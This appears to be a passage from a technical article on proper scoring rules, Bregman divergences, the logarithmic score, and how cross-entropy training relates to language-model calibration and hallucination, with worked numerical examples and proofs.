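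Gneiting and Raftery found a disagreement of this kind in 16,015 records of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest from the first half of 2000. Each record held five computer forecasts and the pressure that followed. They turned each set of five into a bell curve centred on the average forecast, with a width equal to r times the spread of the five, and looked for the r with the best average score. Under four proper rules, the best r ranged from 1.62 to 2.41. All four values were above 1, which indicates that the five forecasts were too close together. Under the linear score, the best r was 0.05, which leaves the forecast with almost no uncertainty. With so many records, sampling noise is unlikely to explain the differences among the proper rules. A likelier explanation is that no single r suits every day. Gneiting and Raftery point to days when the five forecasts nearly coincided, which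 the logarithmic score penalises heavily unless r is large, and the best r under that score was the highest, at 2.41.

*Generalising maximum mean discrepancy* (2026) also allows the true distribution to lie outside the model. For certain divergences, it bounds the expected square root of the divergence between the fitted and true distributions, even when the observations are not independent. The bound requires this square root to lie between two constant multiples of a metric.

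### What the outcomes cannot reveal

The term G(q) dropped out of the construction because no forecast can change it, but it still affects the number that a forecaster receives. For two forecasts p and p′ of the same events, it cancels:

S(p, q) − S(p′, q) = D(q, p′) − D(q, p).

The difference in average scores therefore estimates how much closer one forecast is to the truth than the other, but not how far either is from the truth. An average of 0.275 under the cubic could come from someone who says 0.5 about events with a true probability of 0.7, or from someone who correctly says 0.65, since 0.65³ is also about 0.275.

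If the same event repeats under the same conditions, the observed frequencies estimate q, and G(q̂) estimates the missing term. This does not work when each event has its own probability. Suppose that half of a long list of events happened, and that a forecaster said 0.5 every time. The forecaster's average Brier score, in the reward form, is 0.5. If each event had a probability of 0.5, that is the best possible expected score, and the divergence is zero. If someone with better information could have known every outcome in advance, the best score was 1, and the average divergence is 0.5. Both cases can produce the same list of outcomes. The lecture notes *Evaluation* call the divergence the "excess risk", meaning expected loss above the lowest possible level, and when each event has its own probability, the outcomes alone do not determine that level.

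Even with repeated events, G(q̂) tends to overestimate G(q), because G is convex and q̂ varies around q. With ten events of probability 0.7, an honest forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.58. A forecaster who waits for the outcomes and then fits the best constant expects 0.622 on those same events, but 0.538 on new ones. A fair comparison between fitted forecasts therefore needs outcomes that were not used to fit them.

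### Divergences that have no score

The construction requires the divergence to be linear in the true distribution q once G(q) is set aside. Many well-known ways of comparing distributions lack this property, including total variation distance, which is half the sum of |q_i − p_i|, and squared Hellinger distance, which is the sum of (√q_i − √p_i)². The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of q_i log(q_i/p_i), has it, because it splits into Σ q_i log q_i minus the average of log p_i over outcomes. Reversing the arguments gives the sum of p_i log(p_i/q_i), which lacks the property because q is now inside the logarithm, and that term can't be computed by averaging over outcomes.

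A divergence D has no score if D(q, p) − D(q, p′) fails to be an affine function of q for some pair of forecasts p and p′. For a yes/no event, total variation is |q − p|. With forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8, the difference is −0.6 at both q = 0 and q = 0.2 but −0.2 at q = 0.4, so it is not affine. For the squared Hellinger distance with forecasts of 1 and 0, the difference is 2√(1 − q) − 2√q. This is 2 at q = 0 and 0 at q = 0.5, so an affine function would be 1 at q = 0.25, but the difference there is about 0.73. For the reversed Kullback–Leibler divergence, the difference contains a multiple of log(q/(1 − q)), which is not affine either.

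If we ignore this and average D(e_i, p), treating each outcome as the truth, we get the following results for a true probability of 0.7.

| Divergence | Loss when outcome i occurs | Best report at q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 1 − 2p_i + Σ_j p_j² | 0.7 |
| Total variation | 1 − p_i | 1 |
| Squared Hellinger | 2 − 2√p_i | about 0.845 |
| Reversed Kullback–Leibler | infinite unless p_i = 1 | none, since every report has infinite expected loss |

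Total variation turns into the linear score, with the sign reversed, and brings back its incentive to claim certainty.

These three divergences are f-divergences, which compare distributions through the ratio of their probabilities. Waghmare and Ziegel, citing Csiszár, note that the Kullback–Leibler divergence is the only f-divergence that corresponds to a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery report Nau's result that, for distributions with densities, no proper rule even ranks all forecasts in the same order as the Hellinger distance or total variation.

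A statistician can still fit a model with these divergences by estimating q first. With a short list of outcomes and many repetitions, the observed frequencies can serve as the estimate. With continuous outcomes, every observation may be different, and the raw data have no density to put into the formula. Jana and Basu (2019), in *A Characterization of All Single-Integral, Non-Kernel Divergence Estimators*, describe the usual remedy of smoothing the data into a density estimate. The amount of smoothing then affects the answer, and in many dimensions such estimates converge slowly. Statisticians sometimes accept these drawbacks because minimising the Hellinger distance gives estimates that resist outliers without losing efficiency in large samples. *Estimating divergence functionals and the likelihood ratio by convex risk minimization* (2008) instead estimates f-divergences by fitting the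 ratio of the two densities directly. That also requires solving a separate estimation problem, whereas a scoring rule needs only the forecast and the outcome.

In *Decomposable Pseudodistances and Applications in Statistical Estimation*, Broniatowski, Toma and Vajda (2011) call a divergence "decomposable" if it avoids the smoothing step. Jana and Basu prove that, under general smoothness and convexity conditions, every decomposable divergence that consists of a single integral is a Bregman divergence. Divergences built from several integrals can be exceptions. Jana and Basu give one that combines the logarithms of three integrals, only one of which involves both the truth and the model. A sample average can replace that integral, so no smoothing is necessary. However, the average is inside a logarithm, so the criterion is not a sum of one reward per outcome.

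### Why the mean singles out Bregman losses

As the first step showed, the mean minimises the expected Bregman divergence for every convex function, a result that *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) calls surprising. Banerjee and co-authors proved the converse in *On the optimality of conditional expectation as a Bregman predictor* (2005). Let F(x, y) be the loss from predicting y when the value is x. If the mean of X minimises the expected loss for every random variable X, then, under mild conditions, F is a Bregman divergence.

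For single numbers and a smooth, nonnegative F that is zero when x = y, the proof is short. Let X take only two values, a and b, with mean y. Because y minimises the expected loss, the derivative of that loss with respect to the prediction is zero at y. Writing F_y for the derivative of F in its second argument and rearranging gives

F_y(a, y)/(y − a) = F_y(b, y)/(y − b).

This holds for every a below y and every b above it, so the ratio depends only on y. We call it H(y), so F_y(x, y) = H(y)(y − x). H is never negative, because F would otherwise fall below zero as y moved away from x. A function G whose second derivative is H is therefore convex. Its Bregman divergence D(x, y) has the same derivative in y, G″(y)(y − x), and is also zero at y = x, so F and D are the same function.

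Under a loss outside this class, the best constant prediction therefore differs from the mean for at least some distributions. If a place gets no rain on two days out of three and 9 mm on the third, the mean is 3 mm. The best constant prediction is 3 mm under squared error and under the cubic's divergence, but under absolute error it is the median, 0 mm.

The result has uses beyond forecasting. *Bias-variance decompositions* (2025) uses it to study which losses split cleanly into the error of the average prediction and the variance around that average. *Time dependent loss reweighting for flow matching and diffusion models* (2025) generalises a related proposition by Banerjee and co-authors to justify varying the training loss's weight over time in these generative models.

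Banerjee's theorem covers every random variable, including those with values between 0 and 1, but a probability forecast is scored only against outcomes at the corners of the simplex. Frongillo, presenting joint work with Abernethy, covers both cases. They consider a forecaster who reports the mean of a chosen function φ of the outcome. Under very weak differentiability conditions, they show that the proper losses are the Bregman divergences between φ(outcome) and the report, up to terms that don't depend on the report. If φ sends outcome i to the corner e_i, its mean is the whole probability vector, and these losses are the scoring rules built above. If the outcome is next month's petrol price, φ can be the price itself, and the forecaster reports a single expected price instead of a probability for every possible price.

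## The logarithmic score, maximum likelihood and cross-entropy

The logarithmic score comes from the convex function

G(p) = p_1 log p_1 + … + p_m log p_m,

where 0 log 0 counts as 0. The negative of this function is Shannon entropy, a measure of how uncertain a distribution is. Shannon entropy is 0 when one outcome is certain, and it reaches its maximum, log m, when all m outcomes are equally likely. Logarithms here are natural unless the text says "bits".

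### From entropy to the score

The slope of x log x is log x + 1, so the gradient of G has components G′_j(p) = log p_j + 1. The second derivative, 1/x, is positive, so G is strictly convex. Substituting the gradient into S(p, i) = G(p) + ⟨∇G(p), e_i − p⟩ gives

S(p, i) = Σ_j p_j log p_j + (log p_i + 1) − Σ_j p_j (log p_j + 1)

= Σ_j p_j log p_j + log p_i + 1 − Σ_j p_j log p_j − Σ_j p_j

= log p_i + 1 − 1

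= log p_i.

The +1 from the outcome that occurred cancels because the probabilities sum to 1, and the two copies of Σ_j p_j log p_j also cancel. The score is therefore only the logarithm of the probability assigned to the outcome that occurred, which is minus infinity if that probability was 0. For the sum of squares, the matching terms did not cancel and left −Σ_j p_j² in the score.

The expected score is Σ_i q_i log p_i. Subtracting it from G(q) gives the divergence:

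D(q, p) = Σ_i q_i log q_i − Σ_i q_i log p_i = Σ_i q_i log(q_i/p_i).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The general proof that a Bregman divergence is never negative becomes, in this case, what *Evaluation* calls Gibbs' inequality. With the signs reversed, the expected score becomes the expected loss, or cross-entropy, and the same identity reads

cross-entropy = entropy of q + Kullback–Leibler divergence.

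Suppose again that rain has probability 0.7.

| Report p | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry | Expected score at q = 0.7 | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 | 0.082 |
| 0.7 (honest) | −0.357 | −1.204 | −0.611 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.105 | −2.303 | −0.765 | 0.154 |
| 1.0 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ | ∞ |

When the true probability is 0.7 and the forecast is 0.5, the entropy of 0.611 and the divergence of 0.082 add up to the cross-entropy of 0.693. Swapping the two probabilities gives a divergence of 0.087, so the order of the arguments matters here too.

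### Bits, codes and perplexity

Dividing these quantities by log 2, about 0.693, converts them to bits, giving an entropy of 0.881, a divergence of 0.119 and a cross-entropy of exactly 1. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) gives the usual interpretation, in which cross-entropy is the average number of bits needed to record an outcome with a code designed for the forecast, and the divergence is the average number of extra bits needed because the code was designed for the wrong distribution.

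A code gives each outcome a string of 0s and 1s, and no string may be the beginning of another, so that a reader can tell where each one ends. A code with given string lengths exists exactly when the sum of 2^(−length) over all outcomes is at most 1. When the sum equals 1, the code defines a forecast with p_i = 2^(−length), and the length of outcome i's string is −log₂ p_i, the logarithmic loss in bits.

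Writing 1 for each rainy day and 0 for each dry day takes one bit a day, which is the right code for a forecast of 0.5. If the days are independent and rain has probability 0.7, a better code encodes them in pairs. The pairs rain–rain, rain–dry, dry–rain and dry–dry have probabilities 0.49, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.09. Encoding them with 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits respectively takes an average of 1.81 bits a pair, or 0.905 bits a day. Coding longer blocks brings the average closer to 0.881 bits a day, but no code of this kind can average less.

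Gneiting and Raftery also mention an interpretation of the logarithmic score in terms of gambling returns. A gambler who divides all their money among the outcomes in proportions p_i, at odds that return o_i times the winning stake, multiplies their money by p_i o_i. The logarithm of that factor is log p_i + log o_i. The second term depends only on the outcome, so maximising long-run growth is the same as maximising the logarithmic score. In the lamp game, the player kept each payment and did best by staking everything on red. A player who did this but had to reinvest their winnings would lose everything the first time another colour flashed. If every colour returns three times the winning stake, staking 60% on red and 20% on each of the other two colours multiplies the money by about 1.16 a round in the long run.

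Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy. A forecaster who gives each of k outcomes the same probability has a perplexity of k, so perplexity expresses uncertainty as an equivalent number of equally likely outcomes. It is 2 for the forecast of 0.5 and about 1.84 for the honest forecast of 0.7. Perplexity also depends on the unit of prediction. Two language models can give the same text the same total probability while one predicts it in pieces twice as long. That model's loss per piece is twice as large and its perplexity is the square of the other's, so perplexities of 20 and 400 could describe equally good forecasts.

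### Maximum likelihood is the average logarithmic score

The likelihood of a parameter θ is the probability that the model with that parameter gives to the data. For n independent observations y_1, …, y_n it is a product, so its logarithm is a sum:

log-likelihood = log p_θ(y_1) + … + log p_θ(y_n).

Dividing the log-likelihood by n gives the average logarithmic score. Since n is fixed, the θ that maximizes the likelihood also maximizes the average score. Maximum likelihood is therefore the construction from the previous step with Σ p_i log p_i as the convex function.

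If an event happened 7 times in 10, the likelihood of a constant forecast p is p⁷(1 − p)³, and the average score is

0.7 log p + 0.3 log(1 − p).

The best constant forecast is the observed frequency, 0.7, as it is under any strictly proper rule. The likelihood is 0.00222 at p = 0.7 and 0.00098 at p = 0.5, a ratio of about 2.28. The logarithm of this ratio is 0.823, ten times the divergence of 0.082. In general, for constant forecasts, the likelihood at the observed frequencies q̂ is exp(n D(q̂, p)) times the likelihood at p. With 70 successes in 100, the same two forecasts would give a ratio of about 3,700.

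Waghmare and Ziegel attribute much of the success of maximum likelihood to its explicit formulas for many standard models and its asymptotic optimality under mild conditions. Asymptotic optimality means that no other well-behaved estimator is more precise for large samples from a correct model. If the model is wrong, maximum likelihood finds the closest available distribution in Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the earlier example of summer and winter rain, that gives θ ≈ 0.365. The Brier score gives 0.360 and the cubic score 0.378, and the data don't establish 0.365 as the right value of the three.

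### What next-token training maximises

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and forecasts each token from the ones before it. The probability of a whole text is the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on, even though the tokens are not independent. The log-probability of the text is therefore the sum of the logarithmic scores of its next-token forecasts. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters to maximise the average of these scores over a large body of text, which minimises the average divergence between the true next-token distributions and the model's forecasts.

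The network first computes a real number z_j, called a logit, for each token j in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k).

If token i comes next, the loss is

−log p_i = log Σ_k exp(z_k) − z_i.

The derivative of the first term with respect to z_j is exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k), which is p_j. The second term contributes −1 if j = i and nothing otherwise. The gradient is therefore

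p_j − 1 for the token that occurred, and p_j for every other token,

or forecast minus outcome, with the outcome coded as 1 and 0.

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the second token occurs, the gradient is (0.665, −0.755, 0.090). Training moves the logits in the opposite direction, so the second rises and the other two fall in proportion to their probabilities. Averaged over the true distribution q, the gradient is p_j − q_j, which is zero for every token only when the forecast equals the truth.

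The formula is this simple because the softmax undoes the logarithm in the gradient of G. With the Brier loss and the same softmax, the gradient contains extra factors of p and nearly vanishes when a forecast is confident and wrong.

### What cross-entropy training implies for calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that cross-entropy training pushes a base model, which has had only pretraining, towards a weak form of calibration. They argue that this weak calibration makes some false statements unavoidable.

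Let A be a set of texts to which the model gives total probability p(A), while real text falls in A with probability q(A). Multiply the model's probability for every text in A by s and rescale so that the total is 1 again. The expected loss changes by

log(1 − p(A) + s p(A)) − q(A) log s,

and the derivative at s = 1 is p(A) − q(A). This is forecast minus outcome again, for a whole set of texts. Unless the two probabilities agree, a slight rescaling would lower the loss. Kalai and colleagues take A to be the texts whose probability under the model exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible but false texts. They write δ for the gap between p(A) and q(A).

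The argument that δ is small after training assumes that the model can approximate this rescaling and that training has reached a local minimum of the expected loss, which is a stronger condition than fitting the training sample. The conclusion also applies to only one threshold. A model that gave every plausible text the same probability would have δ = 0 even if it had learned nothing from data.

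To get from calibration to false statements, Kalai and colleagues assume in addition that the training text contains no errors. They imagine a test in which half the texts are real and half are random falsehoods, and a text counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. They prove that

rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid texts. If nothing in the training data distinguishes true birthdays from false ones, the test goes badly and a calibrated model must generate false birthdays.

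Propriety helps explain why. A forecaster who knows nothing about someone's birthday should give each date a probability of about 1/365. That is a good forecast, but a date drawn at random from it is almost always wrong. The training loss rewards the forecast, and the error appears when the model has to produce a single date. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could avoid such errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would then forecast its training text poorly.

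They illustrate the result with a rule of thumb: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. This omits the smaller terms in their theorem, which can still matter. One of them is (35 + 6 log N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a million examples it is 0.118, which lowers the guaranteed error rate from 20% to about 8%, even if δ is zero. With 100 million examples, the guaranteed rate is about 18%. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested an earlier version of the bound and found that treating it as an equation gave coefficients that varied widely with the model and the data. The paper therefore relied only on the qualitative relationship, which seems the right way to use the theorem.

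A language model can be calibrated on single tokens without being calibrated on the meaning of its answers. Asked for the capital of France, it can answer "Paris" or "It's Paris", and its confidence in Paris is the total probability of all such answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for any way of grouping answers, a model's confidence in its most likely group is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment based on that confidence would lower the loss. For example, a model that is right on only 60% of the questions where it is 70% confident could lower its loss by reducing the probability of its most likely group on those questions.

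The theorem does not show that training finds these improvements. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that it finds the ones that are easy for the model to learn, and they expect this to require that the model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it writes the first token. They tested this in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, sampling 50 answers to each question. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, whatever their size. When base models reasoned step by step about mathematics problems, they were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right but made up too small a share of the samples.

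Models trained to follow instructions were often overconfident. One comparison of three related models helps to locate the cause. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers were both trained with cross-entropy. They were better calibrated than a third version that was also trained with direct preference optimisation, which learns from comparisons between answers and does not use a proper loss. The comparison covers only one family of models, but Kalai and colleagues reproduce plots from OpenAI in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

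Nakkiran and colleagues extend their equivalence to every proper loss, so calibration is not unique to the logarithmic score. A model trained to a comparable optimum of the Brier score should be calibrated too.

Calibrated short answers do not guarantee that long generated texts resemble real ones, because divergences add up over tokens. An average excess loss of 0.01 per token amounts to a divergence of 10 over a thousand tokens. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the divergence, which is about 2.2 here. Total variation never exceeds 1, so this bound is uninformative. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes a related failure that Braverman and colleagues found in 2020. The entropy of a model's own text matched its loss on real text for the first tokens, then rose as the text grew longer.

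### Why the logarithm is the only local rule

The logarithmic score is local, meaning it depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966), in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, studied scoring systems for tests in which students state their confidence in each answer. They proved that, with three or more outcomes, the logarithmic score is the only differentiable local rule that is proper, apart from rescaling and adding amounts that depend only on the outcome. Bernardo proved a similar result in 1979 for density forecasts of continuous quantities.

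The proof in Waghmare and Ziegel's review takes the general formula for a proper rule and asks when it gives a local one. For a finite list of outcomes it runs as follows. Suppose that the score is s_i(p_i) when outcome i occurs. An honest forecaster expects G(p) = Σ_j p_j s_j(p_j), whose slopes are

G′_j(p) = s_j(p_j) + p_j s_j′(p_j).

Substituting these into the construction gives

S(p, i) = s_i(p_i) + p_i s_i′(p_i) − Σ_j p_j² s_j′(p_j).

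This must equal s_i(p_i), so p_i s_i′(p_i) must equal the sum at the end. That sum is the same for every outcome i, and therefore

p_1 s_1′(p_1) = p_2 s_2′(p_2) = … = p_m s_m′(p_m).

With three or more outcomes, we can hold p_1 fixed and vary p_2, letting p_3 absorb the difference. The left side doesn't change, so p_2 s_2′(p_2) must be constant. The same argument applies to every outcome. Hence s_i′(p_i) = a/p_i, with the same constant a for all i, and

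s_i(p_i) = a log p_i + b_i.

Propriety requires a to be nonnegative, and strict propriety requires it to be positive. The lecture notes *Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts* (2025) sketch the same argument but omit the factor p_i from the condition. Without that factor, the condition would give a straight line instead of a logarithm.

With two outcomes the argument fails, because p_2 is 1 − p_1 and cannot vary while p_1 stays fixed. Every yes/no rule is local, since the probability of what happened determines the whole forecast. The equations reduce to a single condition,

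p s_1′(p) = (1 − p) s_2′(1 − p),

which many rules satisfy. For the Brier score both sides are 4p(1 − p), and for the cubic score both are 6p²(1 − p). The linear score fails, because p is not equal to 1 − p in general. The same 1966 paper gives a method for generating a "virtually inexhaustible number" of scoring systems for questions with two possible answers.

Assuming differentiability makes the proof short, but *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* (2022) shows that the result holds without it and uses this stronger theorem to argue for the logarithmic score. Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014), in *Information Measures*, quote a theorem that Fischer published in 1972, which also needs no smoothness assumption when the same function scores every outcome.

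### The overlap with f-divergences

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is also one of the f-divergences mentioned earlier, which have the form

D_f(q, p) = Σ_i p_i f(q_i/p_i),

where f is convex and f(1) = 0. Taking f(x) = x log x gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and f(x) = ½|x − 1| gives total variation distance. Every f-divergence satisfies the data processing inequality: if we merge outcomes or add noise to them, in the same way for both distributions, the divergence cannot increase.

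Bregman divergences often violate this inequality. For example, if an observer cannot tell blue from green, the lamp's frequencies of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) become (0.6, 0.4), and the uniform forecast becomes (1/3, 2/3).

| Divergence | Three colours | Blue and green merged |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 0.107 | 0.142 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.148 | 0.148 |

The squared distance grows even though the observer sees less. The Kullback–Leibler divergence stays the same, as it should, because both distributions make blue and green equally likely, so telling the two colors apart gives no evidence about which distribution is right. Jiao and colleagues prove that, with three or more outcomes, the Kullback–Leibler divergence and its multiples are the only Bregman divergences that never increase when a transformation discards only such irrelevant information.

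With two outcomes, other Bregman divergences can satisfy the full data processing inequality. The yes/no Brier divergence is a multiple of (q − p)², the square of the total variation distance. Total variation cannot increase under data processing, so neither can its square. The unqualified claim in *Evaluation* that the divergences of other proper scoring rules violate the inequality is therefore wrong for yes/no events.

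Jiao and colleagues nevertheless show that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, up to a multiple, remains the only divergence in both families when there are just two outcomes. For smooth functions the binary proof is short. Suppose that

G(q) − G(p) − G′(p)(q − p) = p f(q/p) + (1 − p) f((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Differentiating with respect to q gives

G′(q) − G′(p) = f′(q/p) − f′((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Set q = xp and let p shrink to zero while x stays fixed. The last ratio approaches 1, so the change in G′ when a tiny probability is multiplied by x approaches L(x) = f′(x) − f′(1). Multiplying by x and then by y has the same effect as multiplying by xy, so L(xy) = L(x) + L(y). The only continuous functions with this property are multiples of the logarithm. Therefore f′(x) = f′(1) + a log x, and integrating gives

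f(x) = a(x log x − x + 1) + f′(1)(x − 1).

When we put this into the f-divergence, every term except a·x log x adds up to zero, which leaves a times the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The Brier divergence confirms this result because it is not an f-divergence. If a tiny probability p should have been 2p, the squared error is p², while an f-divergence is roughly proportional to p unless f is a straight line between 1 and 2. To match the Brier divergence at other multiples of p as well, f would have to be a straight line everywhere, which would make the f-divergence always zero.

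### Should a near miss earn credit?

Bernardo regarded locality as a requirement. In a passage quoted by Gneiting and Raftery, he argued that an assessment of a scientist's conclusions should consider only the probability given to a small interval around the true value. On this view, it does not matter how the remaining probability was distributed among other values. Gneiting and Raftery call this "subject to debate" and note that atmospheric scientists have proposed distance-sensitive scores since 1969.

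Suppose that three forecasters divide their probability among four temperature bands, from coldest to warmest, and the temperature falls in the third.

| Forecast | Logarithmic score | Brier loss | Loss on cumulative probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: (0.10, 0.60, 0.20, 0.10) | −1.609 | 1.020 | 0.510 |
| B: (0.60, 0.10, 0.20, 0.10) | −1.609 | 1.020 | 0.860 |
| C: (0.60, 0.05, 0.30, 0.05) | −1.204 | 0.855 | 0.785 |

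The last column is the sum of the squared errors in the forecast probabilities that the temperature lies in the first band, in the first two bands and in the first three bands. Only this column distinguishes A, which put most of its probability next to the right band, from B, which put most of it two bands away. A score that isn't local doesn't necessarily reward near misses. The Brier score, for example, isn't local, but it doesn't reward them because it doesn't depend on the order of the bands.

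The two scores' rankings differ most clearly for A and C. The logarithmic score ranks C higher because C gave the right band a higher probability, while the score based on cumulative probabilities ranks A higher because A was closer overall. Someone testing which of two theories better predicted the data has reason to prefer C, since the difference in logarithmic scores is the log of the likelihood ratio. Someone deciding how much heating fuel to buy would probably have done better with A. Both scores are proper, so neither gives a forecaster a reason to misreport. They differ only in how they rank forecasts that are wrong, and no single ranking that follows from Bernardo's premise is right for every purpose.

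Next-token training raises the same question, because a model gets no credit for expecting "big" when the next word is "large". *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) asks why such a local objective works so well and whether losses based on meaning could improve pretraining. The data processing inequality partly answers the first question. Grouping texts by meaning merges outcomes, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and forecast distributions of meanings is at most the divergence between the distributions of texts. A model that forecasts exact wording well therefore forecasts meaning at least as well by this measure, even without credit for synonyms. A loss based on meaning might still speed up learning while the forecasts are poor. The paper defines scores that could serve as such a loss, each of which is the probability that a model's output satisfies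 a stated constraint, but leaves their effect on pretraining to future work.

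## Testing whether a proposed rule is proper

A rule built from a convex function is guaranteed to be proper. Often, though, someone proposes a formula first, because it looks sensible or because a field already uses it, and then has to check whether it rewards honesty. A theorem due to McCarthy and Savage gives a test for any finite list of outcomes, because it shows that every proper rule comes from the tangents of a convex function.

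### The characterisation theorem

Gneiting and Raftery give the theorem its rigorous form. They call a scoring rule regular if every score S(p, i) is a finite number, except that S(p, i) may be −∞ when p_i = 0. So only a forecaster who called an outcome impossible can receive an infinite penalty, and nobody can receive an infinite reward. The theorem says that a regular rule is proper exactly when

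S(p, i) = G(p) + ⟨G′(p), e_i − p⟩

for some convex function G on the simplex, where G′(p) is a subgradient of G at p. The rule is strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex.

For one half of the proof, a rule of this form is proper because the tangent plane at p never rises above G.

For the other half, take any regular proper rule and let G(q) be the expected score of an honest forecast. Since no report does better,

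G(q) = the maximum of S(p, q) over all reports p.

For a fixed report p, S(p, q) = Σ_i q_i S(p, i) is linear in q, and a maximum of linear functions is convex. To see why, take a belief r = (1 − λ)a + λb that lies between two other beliefs a and b. Then

G(r) = (1 − λ)S(r, a) + λS(r, b) ≤ (1 − λ)G(a) + λG(b),

because someone who believes a, or b, cannot gain by reporting r.

The scores also supply the subgradient. For any p and q,

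G(q) ≥ S(p, q) = G(p) + Σ_i (q_i − p_i) S(p, i),

which is the definition of a subgradient, with the scores S(p, 1), …, S(p, m) as the slopes. If we use them as G′(p), then ⟨G′(p), p⟩ equals G(p), and the formula in the theorem returns S(p, i).

If the rule is strictly proper, anyone who believes a or b expects a lower score from reporting r than from reporting honestly, so the inequality for G(r) is strict and G is strictly convex. Conversely, suppose that a proper rule is not strictly proper. Then for some belief q, a different report p earns the same expected score as reporting q, so the plane for p touches G at both points. Between them, G cannot fall below the plane, and convexity stops it from rising above the segment that joins the two points, which lies in the plane. G is therefore straight between p and q, so it is not strictly convex. *Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order* (Bao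 and Takatsu, 2024) gives the full argument and allows for subgradients with infinite entries.

### From the theorem to a test

The proof doubles as a procedure. Compute G(p) = Σ_i p_i S(p, i), check that G is convex, and then check that the scores form a subgradient of G. Where G is smooth, the last check compares slopes. For a yes/no event it requires

S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) = G′(p),

and with more outcomes it requires S(p, i) − S(p, j) = G′_i(p) − G′_j(p) for every pair. Only differences between slopes matter on the simplex.

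The linear score, which rewards exaggeration, shows why convexity alone is not enough. For a yes/no event, it gives a report of p a score of p if the event happens and 1 − p if it doesn't, so G(p) = p² + (1 − p)², which is strictly convex. But S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) is 2p − 1, while the slope of G is 4p − 2. The line for each report therefore meets the graph at p with half the required slope, and except at p = 0.5, it crosses the graph instead of being tangent to it. For the report 0.7, the line has height 0.54 at q = 0.6, where G is 0.52. Someone who believes 0.6 therefore raises their expected score by 0.02 by reporting 0.7.

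We can also use the failed test to repair the rule. Putting the correct slope of this G into the tangent formula gives a score of 4p − 1 − 2p² after a "yes", which is the Brier score.

A rule can pass the slope check and still fail the convexity check. Suppose someone mistakenly pays out the squared error, which is a loss, as a reward. The payment is (1 − p)² after rain and p² after a dry day, so G(p) = p(1 − p). Its slope, 1 − 2p, equals the difference between the payments, but G is concave, so an honest report earns the lowest expected payment of any report.

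Yes/no events allow a faster check. Gneiting and Raftery note that under a strictly proper rule, S(p, 1) always rises with p and S(p, 0) always falls, so a rule that fails either condition is not strictly proper. Passing the check does not prove that a rule is proper, because the linear score passes and is improper. If the rule is smooth and satisfies the slope condition, however, then G″(p) = S′(p, 1)/(1 − p), where S′ is the derivative in p, so a rising S(p, 1) does prove that G is convex.

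Some formulas hide a familiar flaw. Gneiting and Raftery discuss the predictive model choice criterion, a loss that statisticians had recently taken up for comparing models. It adds the squared error of the forecast's mean to the forecast's variance, apparently penalising both inaccuracy and vagueness. For a yes/no event the mean is p and the variance is p(1 − p), so the loss is

Adding p(1 − p) to the squared error gives (1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = 1 − p after a "yes" and p² + p(1 − p) = p after a "no".

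This is 1 minus the linear score. The same thing happens with numerical outcomes, where an honest forecaster expects a loss of twice the true variance, but one who puts all the probability on the mean expects a loss of only the variance.

A formula can also be proper for two outcomes and improper for three. Consider a simplified Brier score that uses only the probability given to the outcome that occurred, S(p, i) = −(1 − p_i)². With two outcomes, it is half of Brier's original score. In general, G′_i(p) is −(1 − p_i)² + 2p_i(1 − p_i), so the slope condition requires p_i(1 − p_i) to be the same for every outcome. Two probabilities that add up to 1 always satisfy this, but the lamp's frequencies (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) give 0.24, 0.16 and 0.16. The best report for the lamp is (5/7, 1/7, 1/7), with an expected score of −0.343, compared with −0.352 for the honest report. G is convex on the simplex with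 three outcomes, as it was for the linear score, so the rule passes the convexity check and fails only the slope check.

One can test a rule without calculus by computing S(p, q) for a grid of reports and beliefs and looking for a belief for which another report has a better expected score than the honest one. One such belief proves the rule improper, but a coarse grid can miss it because some rules fail only near 0 and 1.

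### Kinks and flat stretches

For a yes/no event, the slope of G equals the score if the event happens minus the score if it doesn't. The scores therefore jump where G has a kink, and all reports in a range where G is straight receive the same pair of scores.

The zero-one rule has both. Its convex function is G(p) = max(p, 1 − p), with slope −1 below one half and slope 1 above it. The tangent formula gives

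S(p, 1) = p + (1 − p) = 1 and S(p, 0) = p − p = 0

for every report above one half, and the reverse for every report below it. Honesty therefore ties with every other report on the same side of one half, which is why the rule is proper but not strictly proper.

At p = 0.5 any slope s from −1 to 1 is a subgradient, and the scores are

S(0.5, 1) = 0.5 + 0.5s and S(0.5, 0) = 0.5 − 0.5s.

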